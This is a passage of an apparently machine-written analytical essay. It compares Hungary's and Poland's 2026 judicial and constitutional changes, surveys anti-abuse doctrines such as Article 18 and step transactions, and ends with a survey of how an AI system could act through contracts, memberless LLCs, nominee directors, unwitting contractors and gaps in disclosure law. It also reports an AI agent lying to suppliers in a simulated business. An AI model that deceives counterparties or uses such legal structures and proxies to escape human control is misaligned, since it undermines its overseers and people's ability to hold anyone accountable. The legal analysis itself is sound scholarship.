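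This limit is the hardest of the 2026 changes to describe as restoration. The Hungarian Helsinki Committee, a human rights organisation that supports much of the government's programme, opposed it. Its *Opinion on the Draft Seventeenth Amendment to the Fundamental Law of Hungary* (2026) objected that Tisza had not announced the idea before the election or explained what problem it solved. The change was also not urgent, because the rule would first matter at the next election.

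### Removing the president and five judges

Parliament passed the Seventeenth Amendment on 13 July 2026 by 139 votes to 6. It ended the term of President Tamás Sulyok, whom a Fidesz majority had elected in 2024 to serve until 2029. His successor holds office until a new constitution takes effect, for at most five years. Sulyok announced on 18 July that he had signed the amendment, although he considered it a violation of the rule of law.

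The amendment also restored the retirement age of 70 for constitutional judges, which Fidesz had abolished. 444 reports that the court's president, Péter Polt, and three other judges left on 1 September. The amendment had already forced a fifth judge, the former minister Csaba Hende, to resign, so Tisza could replace a third of the court within months.

Magyar's government defended its haste by pointing to officials who could obstruct it. Fidesz appointees on the Budget Council could veto the budget, and President Sulyok could dissolve parliament if it had not passed one by the end of March. This risk was serious, but the same amendment abolished the Council's veto. That removed the risk whoever was president, so the budget alone did not justify replacing Sulyok.

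The government also claimed a mandate. Tisza's manifesto had promised to end Sulyok's term, and about 70 percent of survey respondents supported his removal. Magyar accused him of staying silent when Fidesz restricted the right to assembly and withdrew Hungary from the International Criminal Court, according to IntelliNews' *Hungarian MPs push through constitutional amendment removing President Tamas Sulyok*. In 2025 Sulyok had also signed, without comment, an amendment that let a minister suspend the citizenship of dual nationals.

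Sulyok answered that these were political complaints. His office argued in *Questions addressed to the Venice Commission* (Sándor-palota, 2026) that restoring the rule of law did not require his removal. Hungary's constitution already had an impeachment procedure, but the Constitutional Court would have decided the case, and the Helsinki Committee doubted that a court filled by Fidesz would judge it independently. That doubt was reasonable, but it also meant that the government never had to prove its accusations against Sulyok to anyone.

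In *The New Constitutional Amendment and the Removal of the President* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), constitutional scholar Nóra Chronowski defends the removal as an exceptional measure with a stated purpose and a time limit. She points out that Fidesz had written similar clauses into the Fundamental Law that ended the terms of the Supreme Court's president and the data protection commissioner. These precedents hurt her case as much as they help it, because European courts ruled against Hungary over both dismissals.

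### The comparison with 2011

Human Rights Watch's *Hungary* (2026) compared the new retirement age with the 2011 law Fidesz used to force out senior judges. The two measures differ in important ways. Fidesz lowered an existing limit from 70 to 62 throughout the judiciary, while Tisza restored an earlier limit for one court, at an age the Helsinki Committee considers standard in Europe.

But both changes lack a gradual transition, the fault the EU Court of Justice objected to in 2012. In 2026 the judges over 70 had about seven weeks between the vote and their last day. Parliament could have applied the limit only to future appointments, but then Polt would have kept his seat.

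The Helsinki Committee accepted that the court needed new judges. It wanted to end the terms of every judge whom Fidesz had chosen without meaningful participation by the opposition, provided that new rules gave today's opposition a real part in choosing their replacements. This would have removed more judges than the amendment did but given Tisza less control over the court. The amendment left the election of judges to a two-thirds majority of parliament, which Tisza holds by itself.

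Fidesz asked the Constitutional Court to annul the amendment. The court refused in August, as it had in the foundations case, because it could not review an amendment's content. Tímea Drinóczi calls this a "positional reversal" in Verfassungsblog's *Constitutional Politics in Action* (2026), since Fidesz's 2013 rule against such review now protected Tisza. The dissenting judges, including Polt, revived the reasoning the court had used against Fidesz in December 2012, when it asked whether the Transitional Provisions belonged to the constitution.

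Several judges who voted to reject the challenge still criticised the amendment. András Patyi wrote that as a scholar he found parts of it doubtful, but as a judge he had no power to review them. Sulyok had earlier asked the court whether parliament could use an amendment to cut short an official's term, but seven judges asked to withdraw because of conflicts of interest, and Polt took the case off the agenda before the court gave an answer.

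### Consultation and the Venice Commission

The government published the draft on 22 June and gave the public five days to comment. The Helsinki Committee read Hungarian law as requiring at least eight. It also complained that the government had justified the whole amendment with a few general sentences. The Committee thought detailed reasons would help people distinguish this use of a two-thirds majority from Fidesz's and make it harder for a later government to cite the removals as a precedent.

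On 29 May Sulyok had asked the Venice Commission for an opinion, and its delegation visited Budapest on 2 July. Four days later the government chose an urgent parliamentary procedure without promising to wait for the opinion, according to Origo's *Nem hajlandó a kormány bevárni a Velencei Bizottság állásfoglalását, nekimennek Sulyok Tamásnak* (2026). After parliament passed the amendment, the Commission switched from its urgent procedure to its ordinary one and postponed the matter until October.

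The government then asked the Commission to consider questions about the planned new constitution as well. In late November, Sereg (2026) reported in *Egyre több a kérdőjel Sulyok Tamás ügyében, a kormány lépése is bekavart* that the Commission expected to adopt its opinion on 11–12 December. By then Sulyok had been out of office for more than four months. The opinion could still influence the new constitution, but it would come too late to help parliament decide whether to remove him.

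Fidesz gave the Commission its own analysis in October. Origo's *Súlyos alkotmányossági aggályokat fogalmazott meg a Fidesz a Tisza-kormány intézkedései miatt* (2026) lists its main complaints, including the exclusion of former members of parliament and the shortened terms of the president and five judges. Fidesz also criticised the new National Asset Recovery and Protection Office, which searches for misused public property and can bring criminal prosecutions. It said the office's powers were extremely broad and that people had limited means of challenging some of its measures. Fidesz has an obvious interest in objecting, since its allies may face investigation, but the complaint still matters because a later government could use the same office against Tisza.

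### Poland's refused oaths

Tusk's government began by refusing to publish the Constitutional Tribunal's rulings, as Beata Szydło's Law and Justice government had in 2016. It argued, as Szczerbiak explains, that the three disputed judges and their successors, together with two improperly appointed Tribunal presidents, had "contaminated" the whole body. European judgments support the criticism of the appointments, but a government that withholds rulings is still deciding for itself which court may check it.

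At first, the coalition did not fill vacant seats on the Tribunal. In March 2026 the Sejm began electing judges, but President Karol Nawrocki swore in only two of the first six. One reason his office gave was that only two of the seats had become vacant during his presidency, according to 300Polityka's *Dlaczego prezydent przyjął ślubowania tylko od 2 sędziów TK* (2026).

The Tribunal's 2015 ruling also depended on such dates, but those dates determined which parliament could elect a judge and left the president no choice about whether to administer the oath.

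The other four judges took their oaths in parliament before a notary and sent them to Nawrocki in writing. When they arrived for work, the Tribunal's president, Bogdan Święczkowski, a former senior prosecutor close to Law and Justice, turned them away. In May the European Court of Human Rights issued an interim measure ordering the Tribunal to accept them, but the Tribunal denied that the European court had authority in the matter. Notes from Poland's *Polish constitutional court endorses president's right not to swear in new judges* (2026) reports that the Tribunal then ruled in Nawrocki's favour.

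In June, a committee of the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly asked the Venice Commission about the president's role in swearing in judges. By September, the Sejm had elected eight judges, and President Nawrocki had refused to swear in five of them. The Commission scheduled its opinion for adoption on 9–10 October, according to its *Poland* (2026). Its opinions are not binding, so the Commission could advise the two sides but could not seat the judges.

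### Who could suspend the Tribunal's president

At the end of October one of those five, Anna Korwin-Piotrowska, claimed authority as the member with the longest judicial career. She suspended Święczkowski and his deputy for a month and took temporary control. The new judges entered the building under the protection of state security officers, while supporters of the right-wing opposition protested at the gates. Nawrocki cut short a trip to Senegal and went to the Tribunal in the early hours to condemn what had happened.

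Korwin-Piotrowska then convened a general assembly of the judges, which needed two-thirds of them to attend, and eight came. Her opponents counted all 15 seats, which made the quorum ten. Her supporters excluded the two suspended judges and the last of the disputed judges from the Law and Justice years, which left 12 judges and a quorum of eight.

The second calculation works only if the new judges' oaths are valid. Five of the eight judges who attended had taken their oaths in parliament, including Korwin-Piotrowska, who ordered the suspensions. If those oaths do not count, only three qualified judges were present, and she had no power to suspend anyone. A neutral court could settle the question, but the dispute is about who sits on the court that would normally do so.

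*Crisis in Poland*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, rejects Law and Justice's description of the events as a coup. It argues that Polish law gives no clear guide for dealing with a Tribunal president who refuses to convene the judges and sidelines those he disagrees with. Four former presidents of the Tribunal considered the intervention the only viable legal solution left. The analysis also predicts that the half of society that trusted the old Tribunal will never trust the new one.

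The government also tried ordinary legislation. It drafted a bill on the status of about 3,000 judges whom presidents had appointed through the judicial council that Law and Justice reconstituted in 2017. Poland's Supreme Court and the European Court of Human Rights had found that the council lacked independence. The Venice Commission examined a draft in February 2026 and adopted its opinion in March after an "unusually lengthy" debate, according to Polskie Radio's *Venice Commission formally adopts opinion on Poland's 'neo-judge' legislation* (2026).

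On 30 November Nawrocki vetoed the bill. Notes from Poland's *Poland's president vetoes government bill to resolve status of illegitimately appointed judges* (2026) quotes his objection that it would "divide judges into better and worse". He also said it would weaken the president's constitutional authority to appoint judges. Poland's government, unlike Hungary's, had waited for outside advice, but it could not make the bill law.

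These two cases fit the pattern from the earlier takeovers, in which governments broke rules mostly when they lacked the votes to change them. Magyar had a two-thirds majority and could remove a president by amendment. Tusk, who had no such majority, relied on improvised oaths and a disputed quorum. That difference doesn't mean Tusk's intentions are worse, which is another reason to be careful about inferring a government's purpose from how lawfully it acts.

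### Criteria for telling restoration from aggrandizement

The Helsinki Committee drew its conditions for removing office-holders from the Venice Commission's advice to Poland. The government should publish clear reasons, consult widely, avoid disproportionate harm to the people concerned and let an independent procedure choose their successors. These conditions are useful, but a leader patiently accumulating power could publish clear reasons, consult widely and still end up with friendly judges.

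An aggrandizer mainly aims to become hard to remove or overrule, so two useful tests of a change are whether it makes its author easier to remove or reverse and whether it restricts the author as well as opponents. Consultation and an expiry date provide further evidence. The table applies these criteria to Hungary's main changes.

| Change in Hungary | Easier to remove or reverse the government? | Binds the government too? | Consultation | Expires? |
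| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eight-year limit for prime ministers | Partly: Magyar must eventually leave, but Orbán cannot return | Yes | None | No |
| 12-year limit for members of parliament | No | Mostly from 2038 | Five days | No |
| Ending the president's term | No | No | Five days | The successor's term does, within five years |
| Retirement at 70 for constitutional judges | No: Tisza elects the replacements | Yes, its own appointees must also retire | Five days | No |
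| Fewer subjects that need a two-thirds law | Yes | Yes | Five days | No |

The last row is the best evidence that Tisza is restoring democracy. The amendment removed the two-thirds requirement from areas such as taxation, public finances and the management of state assets. Tisza could have kept the requirement and used its majority to lock in its policies, as Fidesz had done. Now a successor with an ordinary majority can repeal them. The government also restored the Constitutional Court's power to review tax and budget laws, so its own laws can be challenged, although judges it chose will hear some of those cases.

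These criteria can mislead if applied too literally. Winner compensation applied to every party, yet it mostly helped Fidesz until Tisza overtook it. The 12-year limit also applies to everyone, but at the next election it will exclude Fidesz's experienced members and hardly any of Tisza's. It is better to ask whom a rule will affect while its author is still in office. A rule that binds its author is also weaker if the author can repeal it. Tisza could abolish the eight-year limit with the same two-thirds majority that passed it, though Magyar would then have to explain to voters why he deserved more time than Orbán.

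Expiry dates can also mislead, because temporary measures can have lasting results. The new president may stay until 2031, past the next scheduled election, if Tisza has not finished its constitution. Constitutional judges serve nine years, so a judge elected in 2026 can remain until 2035 unless they turn 70 first. A short consultation is weak evidence of bad intentions, since a government that fears obstruction has an honest reason to hurry.

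Poland does worse on some of these criteria, partly because its government had fewer lawful options. Święczkowski's suspension lasted only a month, but it could help judges elected by the current majority control the Tribunal for much longer. Tusk's supporters are defending a general rule, rather than just a result, only if they would also accept a future Law and Justice majority electing judges, swearing them in before parliament without the president, and letting them suspend the Tribunal's leaders.

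ECFR proposes that Poland's parties agree to replace the Tribunal with a new one under common rules, probably after the election due in autumn 2027. Polls suggest no clear majority, so neither side can be sure of controlling the appointments, and both have reason to want fair rules. Hungary's government has less need to compromise. It plans to spend several years preparing a new constitution and then put it to a referendum, according to Telex's *Hungarian Parliament adopts amendment to Fundamental Law* (2026). A referendum alone would not guarantee a fair result, as Turkey's 2017 vote showed. It will matter more whether the new constitution gives the opposition a say in choosing judges while Tisza still has enough votes to choose them alone.

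## Legal doctrines that look past form to purpose

Unlike a voter, a judge needs a legal rule that permits asking whom a reform will help. Anti-abuse doctrines are such rules, and they let a court condemn a formally lawful act because of its purpose or overall result. Tax authorities and takeover regulators have used them for decades. They are harder for courts to apply to governments, since a government can defy the judges or choose new ones.

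### Reviewing amendments by content

Many courts that review a constitutional amendment look only at how parliament passed it. India's Supreme Court went further in 1973, in the Kesavananda Bharati case. It held by seven votes to six that parliament may amend any part of the constitution but may not destroy its "basic structure". The phrase does not appear in the constitution, and judges have decided case by case what it covers, including free elections and judicial review.

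Prime Minister Indira Gandhi soon tested the doctrine. In June 1975 a High Court annulled her election to parliament for campaign malpractice. Her government declared a state of emergency, and parliament amended the constitution to validate her election and bar courts from reviewing it. The Supreme Court struck down that part of the amendment in November. Gandhi still kept her seat, because parliament had also changed the election statute retroactively and the judges accepted that change.

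In 1976 India's parliament passed an amendment that barred courts from reviewing any constitutional amendment. India's Supreme Court struck down the ban in 1980, reasoning that a parliament with a limited power to amend the constitution cannot use that power to remove the limit. Hungary's judges, by contrast, obeyed a similar ban in 2026.

The same reasoning can help an incumbent. In 2016 Bolivian voters narrowly rejected a constitutional amendment that would have let President Evo Morales run again. The next year the country's constitutional tribunal let him run anyway, holding that the constitution's term limits violated his human right to stand for election. The tribunal judged the constitution by its content and set aside the part that constrained the president. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights advised in 2021 that no right to indefinite re-election exists, but Morales had already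 run in 2019 and resigned amid protests over the vote count.

### Misuse of power

Administrative courts have long examined officials' purposes. In the 1870s the French state took over the manufacture of matches and had to compensate manufacturers whose factories it closed. A prefect closed one factory under his power to police dangerous workplaces, which would have spared the state from compensating its owner. In 1875 the Council of State annulled his order because the law had given him that power to protect safety, and he had used it to save money on the finance minister's instructions.

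French lawyers call this *détournement de pouvoir*, or misuse of power. The instructions made the misuse fairly easy to prove in the factory case. An official who leaves no such record and can point to a real fire hazard is much harder to catch. The doctrine also does not let administrative courts annul a statute.

Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights extends the idea to rights by forbidding states to apply permitted restrictions "for any purpose other than those for which they have been prescribed". According to the European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 18 of the European Convention on Human Rights* (2026), the drafting records describe the danger as states suppressing rights through minor measures, on the pretext of organising how people exercise them or safeguarding the letter of the law. This is close to what Varol later called stealth authoritarianism.

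An applicant must invoke Article 18 together with another right, such as liberty, but can win on Article 18 even if the state did not violate the other right. A detention can therefore have a proper legal basis and still breach the Convention because of its purpose.

### The predominant-purpose test

For years, applicants rarely won under Article 18. Verfassungsblog (2017) explains that they needed direct proof of an illegitimate purpose, such as a written agreement, which was exceptionally hard to provide.

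The European Court of Human Rights set out a new approach in November 2017, in a case brought by Vano Merabishvili, a former prime minister of Georgia. Governments often act for more than one reason, so the judges ask which purpose was predominant. If that purpose was permitted, the state has not breached Article 18, even if it also had an improper one. The judges consider all the circumstances as they evolve, according to Strasbourg Observers (2017). The court's *Overview of the Case-law of the ECHR 2017* adds that they also weigh how reprehensible the alleged purpose is and apply no special standard of proof. They can therefore infer a purpose from circumstantial evidence.

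Merabishvili's detention began as an ordinary criminal matter, and according to Lexploria's summary, the court unanimously found no violation of the rule on lawful detention. But officials later took him secretly from his cell and questioned him late at night about an earlier prime minister's death and a former president's bank accounts. 1TV's *Strasbourg Court releases decision over former Georgian PM Vano Merabishvili* reports that the court treated the detention as one continuous situation. The detention's predominant purpose had changed from investigating offences to obtaining this information, which breached Article 18.

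Eight of the 17 judges disagreed. In *Joint partly dissenting opinion*, Raimondi, Spano and colleagues accepted the new principles and called the test "a very high threshold", but differed from the majority on how it applied to the facts. Other applicants have failed to meet that threshold. In *Case of Melia v. Georgia* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights considered an opposition politician whose detention rested on reasonable suspicion and reasoned court decisions, and found that no ulterior purpose had been established.

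### Kavala, Demirtaş and the limits of enforcement

Osman Kavala, a Turkish businessman who helped set up many civic organisations, has been in custody since October 2017. The authorities accused him of trying to overthrow the government through the 2013 Gezi Park protests and the 2016 coup attempt. In December 2019 the Strasbourg court found no reasonable suspicion against him. Bianet's *A comprehensive legal summary of the ECtHR Grand Chamber’s judgment* (2026) notes that the accusations rested largely on protected activities, such as human rights work and contacts with journalists. The court concluded that the purpose of his detention was to silence him and called for his immediate release.

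A Turkish court acquitted Kavala in February 2020, but the authorities detained him again on separate allegations before he could leave prison, according to the Stockholm Center for Freedom's *Council of Europe asks Turkey to detail steps toward Kavala’s release*. Another court later overturned the acquittal, and in 2022 he received a life sentence without parole. Each new charge gave his detention a new legal basis, but when the Strasbourg court compared the facts behind the charges in July 2022, it found that prosecutors had mostly relabelled the old facts.

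The European Court of Human Rights delivered its third Kavala judgment on 25 August 2026, finding by 15 votes to 2 that his trial and conviction also served to silence him. The Court's *Türkiye must release Mr Kavala immediately* (2026) says his conviction is "null and void" under Convention law, and places the case in a wider pattern of prosecuting political opponents, journalists and rights defenders under broadly interpreted criminal laws.

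Turkish courts still refused to release Kavala. Bianet's *Yargı, AİHM'nin Osman Kavala'yı tahliye kararına uymayı bir kez daha reddetti* (2026) reports that an Istanbul court rejected his request on 13 October, and another upheld the refusal on 13 November. They reasoned that he had not exhausted his remedies in Turkey, because his application to the Constitutional Court was still pending. The European Court of Human Rights had rejected the same argument in August.

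The Council of Europe's Committee of Ministers, which supervises compliance, criticised the October refusal and asked Turkey for information before its December meeting, according to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *Туреччина не буде звільняти активіста Осману Кавалу всупереч рішенню ЄСПЛ* (2026). Rights groups said in a joint statement, carried in Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye* (2026), that the Council had yet to take meaningful action to secure compliance.

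Selahattin Demirtaş, a former co-leader of the pro-Kurdish party HDP, has been in prison since November 2016. In 2020 the Strasbourg court found that his detention served to stifle pluralism. He had been in custody during the 2017 constitutional referendum and the 2018 presidential election. Another judgment calling for his release, issued in July 2025, is now final, but Bianet's *Demirtaş, Özel'e yanıt verdi* reports that he was still in prison on 24 November 2026.

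In September, the Council of Europe's *H46-42 Selahattin Demirtaş (No. 2) group v. Turkey (Application No. 14305/17)* (2026) urged Turkey to free Demirtaş by all available means, including a new law that could postpone some sentences and is tied to the disarmament of the Kurdish militant group PKK. If that law covers him, his release may result more from a political settlement than from the European Court of Human Rights.

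Turkish judges have also ignored Turkey's own Constitutional Court. In October 2023 it found that keeping Can Atalay in prison after his election to parliament violated his rights. He stayed in prison, and Bianet's *ECtHR* reports that in November 2026 the Strasbourg court found a breach of Article 18 in his case too.

Pressure did work on Azerbaijan, which released the opposition politician Ilgar Mammadov in 2018, four years after his first Article 18 judgment and several months after the Committee of Ministers began proceedings over the country's non-compliance. An Article 18 judgment can therefore establish what a government was doing, but the prisoner's release depends on what the government expects to lose by keeping him.

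### Adding up the steps in tax law

Taxpayers also try to reach a forbidden result through permitted steps. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted some shares that her company owned. If the company had handed them over directly, she would have owed tax on a dividend. Instead she created a new company, had the shares moved into it, dissolved it within days and took the shares. She then claimed the more favourable tax treatment given to corporate reorganisations. She had followed the wording of the statute, but in 1935 the US Supreme Court ruled that the new company had served no business purpose, so the dividend tax applied.

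American courts later developed the step-transaction doctrine, which lets them treat several formally separate steps as one for tax purposes. They may combine steps if the taxpayer was bound from the start to complete them, if all were part of a plan to reach a particular result, or if the early steps would have been pointless without the rest.

Many countries have also enacted a general anti-avoidance rule. A 2016 EU directive requires member states to ignore arrangements that are not genuine and that have a main purpose of gaining a tax advantage contrary to the aim of the law. An arrangement can include several steps. Proving that a purpose was one of the main ones is easier than proving that it was predominant, as Article 18 requires, but the tax authority must also show that the arrangement lacks valid commercial reasons.

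### Looking behind companies and shareholders

Company law normally treats a company as separate from its owners. A court that pierces the corporate veil disregards this separation, usually because someone has abused it. In a 1962 English case, a man agreed to sell his land, then changed his mind and transferred the land to a company he controlled so that the buyer could not get it. The court ordered both him and the company to complete the sale. English courts now apply the doctrine narrowly, mainly against people who use a company to evade an existing obligation.

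In British law, a shadow director is someone whose instructions a company's directors are accustomed to follow. A shadow director can owe duties to the company without appearing in its records. Proof requires a pattern of instructions and obedience, but not a bad purpose. Professional advice does not count as instruction, so an influential lawyer or consultant may escape the rule. How the rule would apply to an AI system is a separate problem.

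Takeover rules also look for coordination. Under Britain's Takeover Code, an investor who reaches 30 percent of a company's voting shares must normally offer to buy out everyone else. Suppose a company has 100 million shares, and three allies buy 12 million each:

- Counted separately, each holds 12 percent and owes the other shareholders nothing.
- Counted together, they hold 36 percent. They reached 30 percent when the third ally bought a six-millionth share.
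- They must therefore offer to buy the other 64 million shares, at no less than the highest price any of them paid in the previous year. If that was £5, the offer could cost £320 million.

The allies have a strong reason to hide their agreement, so the Code also covers informal understandings to obtain or consolidate control. It presumes that some parties, such as a parent company and its subsidiaries, act together unless they show otherwise. For investors with no obvious connection, the regulator has to rely on evidence such as matching purchases or shared funding. Three investors who independently want the same thing are not acting in concert. If they bought independently and later agreed to cooperate, the regulator normally doesn't require an offer until one of them buys more.

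### Who proves purpose, and when

| Doctrine | Who has to make the case | Main evidence | When the acts are added up |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic structure | The challenger, who need not prove a motive | The amendment's content and effect | Usually one amendment at a time |
| Article 18 | In practice, mostly the applicant | Timing, charges, officials' statements, similar cases | Often years later, after national proceedings |
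| Step transaction | In US courts, usually the taxpayer challenging the tax bill | Contracts, timing, business reasons | After the steps, when the authority assesses the tax |
| Shadow director | The party bringing the claim | Instructions and how directors responded | Over a period, often after the company fails |
| Acting in concert | The regulator, helped by presumptions | Purchases, funding, family and corporate ties | When the group reaches the threshold |

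The private-law rules have practical advantages. Tax authorities can demand documents, and a late decision can still recover the money. The takeover rule also sets a threshold of 30 percent. Constitutional law has no similar threshold for when changes to courts, election rules and the media together give one party too much control, and a judge who wanted to add up those changes would first have to decide how much weight to give each one.

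Giving judges this discretion makes it harder for people to plan, because they may be penalised even when they have obeyed all the other rules. Britain's general anti-avoidance rule limits this problem by requiring the tax authority to consult an independent panel and to show that nobody could reasonably regard the arrangement as a reasonable course of action. Constitutional judges seldom face such checks. In 2015, for example, India's Supreme Court used the basic structure doctrine to strike down an amendment that gave politicians a role in appointing judges. The court said it was protecting judicial independence, but the ruling also preserved senior judges' control over appointments.

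Doctrines about purpose also give a captured court more power. If Hungary's Constitutional Court had had the authority to review the content of constitutional amendments, it could have struck down Fidesz's Fourth Amendment in 2013. But in 2026, with judges Fidesz had chosen, the court could have used the same authority to keep President Sulyok and the court's own president in office.

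## The legal means open to an AI system: agents, companies and contracts

Courts applying tax and company law can look behind a legal form for the person who controls it. An AI system cannot be that person because the law does not treat it as a legal person, meaning a human being, company or other body that can hold rights and duties in its own name. It cannot own money, sign a lease or sue anyone. When it does something with legal effect, such as accepting an offer, the law attributes the act to a person, usually whoever deployed the system.

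Agency law treats an "AI agent" as an instrument, despite the name. In law, an agent's acts bind another party, the principal, and Powell explains in *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* that only a person can be either one. If an AI agent orders stock for a shop, the shop's owner has bought the stock, much as the owner of a vending machine sells the drinks in it.

### How automated contracts bind their users

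American law let computer programs form contracts long before today's AI systems existed. The *Uniform Electronic Transactions Act* (1999) is a model statute that every state except New York has adopted. Minnesota's version, in the Revisor of Statutes' *Automated Transactions*, lets two programs form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what they did. A person can also form a contract with a program, for example by clicking a button that they know will complete a purchase.

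The United Nations' trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024. It has legal force only in countries that enact it. The official guide, published by UNCITRAL (2025), describes automated systems as tools without a will or legal personality of their own. The model law attributes their acts as follows:

1. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing a system's acts, that procedure applies.
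2. Otherwise, the act belongs to the person who uses the system for that purpose. Courts can consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The user does not have to know about the particular act.
3. A surprising result is not enough by itself to prevent attribution.

An optional article covers automated actions that a party did not expect. Suppose a restaurant's purchasing system orders 6,000 eggs when the owner expected 600. The supplier can normally hold the restaurant to the order, but loses that right under this article if the owner could not reasonably have expected the order and the supplier knew, or should have known, that the owner did not expect it. The order for 6,000 eggs might meet neither condition, though an order for six million would probably meet both.

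Courts have reached similar results without the model law. In 2017 a trading program on a Singapore exchange sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price because the exchange's software had failed. The exchange reversed the trades, but in 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal held that it had no right to. The judges asked what the program's author had known, which made sense because the program always gave the same output for the same input. The author of a less predictable AI system may have had no relevant thoughts about the trade.

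In 2024 Air Canada tried to avoid responsibility for wrong advice its website's chatbot had given a customer, suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to compensate the customer.

### Where attribution becomes uncertain

Several people or companies may count as the "user" of one system. A developer trains the model, another company offers it as a service, a shop configures it and an employee gives it instructions. UNCITRAL's model law covers only the parties to the contract, and leaves any claim against the developer or service provider to other law. Businesses can settle some of these questions in advance in their contracts. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) is a project to draft standard terms for the European Law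 Institute, which has not yet approved them.

Attributing an agent's actions to its owner also doesn't settle liability, especially for wrongs that require intent. Daily Sabah's *Meet Mona* reports that an AI agent running a simulated vending business lied to suppliers about competitors' prices to get better terms. If a real shop's agent did this without the owner's knowledge, the purchase would still count as the owner's, but a court might struggle to find that anyone had intended to deceive. UNCITRAL considered a rule on the user's state of mind but left the question to judges.

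The rules work least well when nobody is using the system. Suppose a copy of an AI model runs on a rented server, pays the rent from its earnings and has no operator. A court could look for the last person who controlled it or for someone who benefits. If it found nobody, the other side of a contract would have no one to sue. Careful businesses would probably refuse to deal with such a system, so it would need a legal person to act through.

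### Whether software could control a company

Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, argued that a company could fill this role. An LLC, or limited liability company, is a flexible American business form whose owners are called members. Most of the rules for running it are set by a private contract called the operating agreement. Bayern proposed that this agreement could commit the company to follow a program's decisions, and that the company might then continue after its last member had left. The software would have no rights itself, but it would direct a company that could own property, make contracts and go to court.

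The lawyer Matthew Scherer objected that this misreads the statutes. New York, for example, defines an LLC as an organisation of "one or more persons", so in his view a company without members is no longer an LLC. In *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019), Bayern replied that the definition doesn't determine when a company ends. New York's statute describes situations in which an LLC survives the loss of its last member, and Virginia lets an LLC begin without members and sets no default deadline for finding some.

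These provisions prove that an LLC can exist without members for a time, but legislators wrote them for practical gaps, such as when a lawyer sets up a company before its owners are ready to use it. AI-law scholars writing in Technical.ly give the example of a firm whose partners have all died, and they doubt that legislators were thinking of AI. Minnesota's default rule dissolves an LLC after 90 consecutive days without members. Bayern's argument depends on courts treating a temporary exception as a permanent arrangement, and a judge who considers a statute's purpose could easily refuse.

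Scherer objects more broadly that courts would not tolerate the result. Bayern answers that company law has accepted strange ideas before, such as the one-person company, which lawyers once regarded as exploiting a loophole and which is now routine. He also argues that software could have practical control of a company that still had human members, if the operating agreement made it almost impossible for them to change anything. Ordinary companies become deadlocked too, so a judge would have trouble deciding which companies had gone too far.

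This second argument is stronger because it does not depend on an LLC without members. Hungary's asset foundations are a human precedent, since their boards controlled property that later governments could not easily recover. However, members of a deadlocked LLC can ask a court to dissolve it, although courts rarely do. Outsiders can still sue the company, and regulators can act against it.

One state that permits autonomous entities might be enough, because American courts generally judge a company's internal affairs by the law of the state where it was formed. Bayern (2019) concluded in an Oxford law blog that only a fundamental overhaul of business law could prevent such entities.

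The law professor Lynn LoPucki agreed that such companies were possible and was alarmed by them. *Algorithmic Entities* (LoPucki, 2018) says that the survival of the human race might depend on rejecting Bayern's premises. It predicts that companies without human controllers would do best in crime and terrorism, where they have the greatest advantage over companies run by people. For example, a court cannot imprison software. A company would also let the software trade and accumulate wealth without revealing what it was. LoPucki doubted that governments could stop this, since they often do not know who controls the companies they register and compete to attract them.

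Neither side has a test case. Bayern's 2019 essay cites no ruling on a software-controlled company, and no published decision appears to have upheld one since. In *A Q&A with Shawn Bayern* (Cambridge University Press, 2021), he maintained that these structures already work, but conceded that everything in law is open to dispute. Registering such a company would prove little, because the usual form requires its name, address and contact for legal documents, but not the identity of whoever makes its decisions. Wyoming came closest to open acceptance in 2021, when it let founders register certain blockchain-based companies as "algorithmically managed". But these companies have members, so they do not settle whether a company could exist without any.

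### Acting through people

An AI system could also rely on proxies, meaning people or organisations that act for it, knowingly or not. In each case below, someone can be held legally responsible, but that person may not have made the decision.

| Proxy | Who is legally responsible | What outsiders see |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A nominee director, who sits on a board on another party's behalf | The director, who owes the company the usual duties | The director's name |
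| An employee who follows a system's advice | The employer, if the employee had authority to act | An ordinary business decision |
| A contractor who does not know whom the work serves | The contractor, and the company that placed the order | That company's name, at most |
| An official who adopts a system's draft | The public body | A properly adopted decision |

Delaware, where many large American companies are registered, requires corporate directors to be human, and British companies need at least one human director. A nominee who just obeyed an AI system would probably breach the duty to exercise independent judgment, but someone would have to discover the breach. The shadow-director rule applies to persons, so it would not cover the system directly. A court would have to attribute the system's instructions to its operator, if it had one.

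Contractors often have no right to know who will benefit from their work. In English and American law, a person can usually make a contract for someone else, called an undisclosed principal, without saying so. This normally does little harm, because the principal can be held responsible once identified. An AI system can't be held responsible, so the contractor could claim only against the intermediary.

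A law that officials pass is valid regardless of who or what drafted it. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, in Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance about stolen water meters. The councillor who proposed it revealed afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. His colleagues had a chance to read the text and found nothing wrong with it, so it is hard to say that not knowing about ChatGPT's role harmed anyone. Undisclosed AI drafting would matter more if one system drafted many measures whose combined effect served a purpose that no official had noticed.

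### What disclosure rules reach

Disclosure laws mainly serve to identify the people or organisations behind an activity, as beneficial ownership registers do for companies. The US Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required most small companies to report anyone who owned at least 25 percent of the company or exercised substantial control over it. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States, leaving the requirement only for foreign companies that register to do business there. An American LLC of the kind Bayern describes would therefore not have to report.

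A stricter register might still not reveal a software controller. If a company in the European Union cannot identify a beneficial owner, it must usually name its senior managers instead. An investigator would then find a real manager, with no sign that the manager always followed a program's instructions.

Lobbying law has a similar gap. In the United States, lobbying firms must name their clients and the individuals who lobby for them, but they need not name whoever chose the arguments or wrote the drafts. A company that let an AI system set its political priorities would file under its own name, and its filing could be accurate without mentioning the system.

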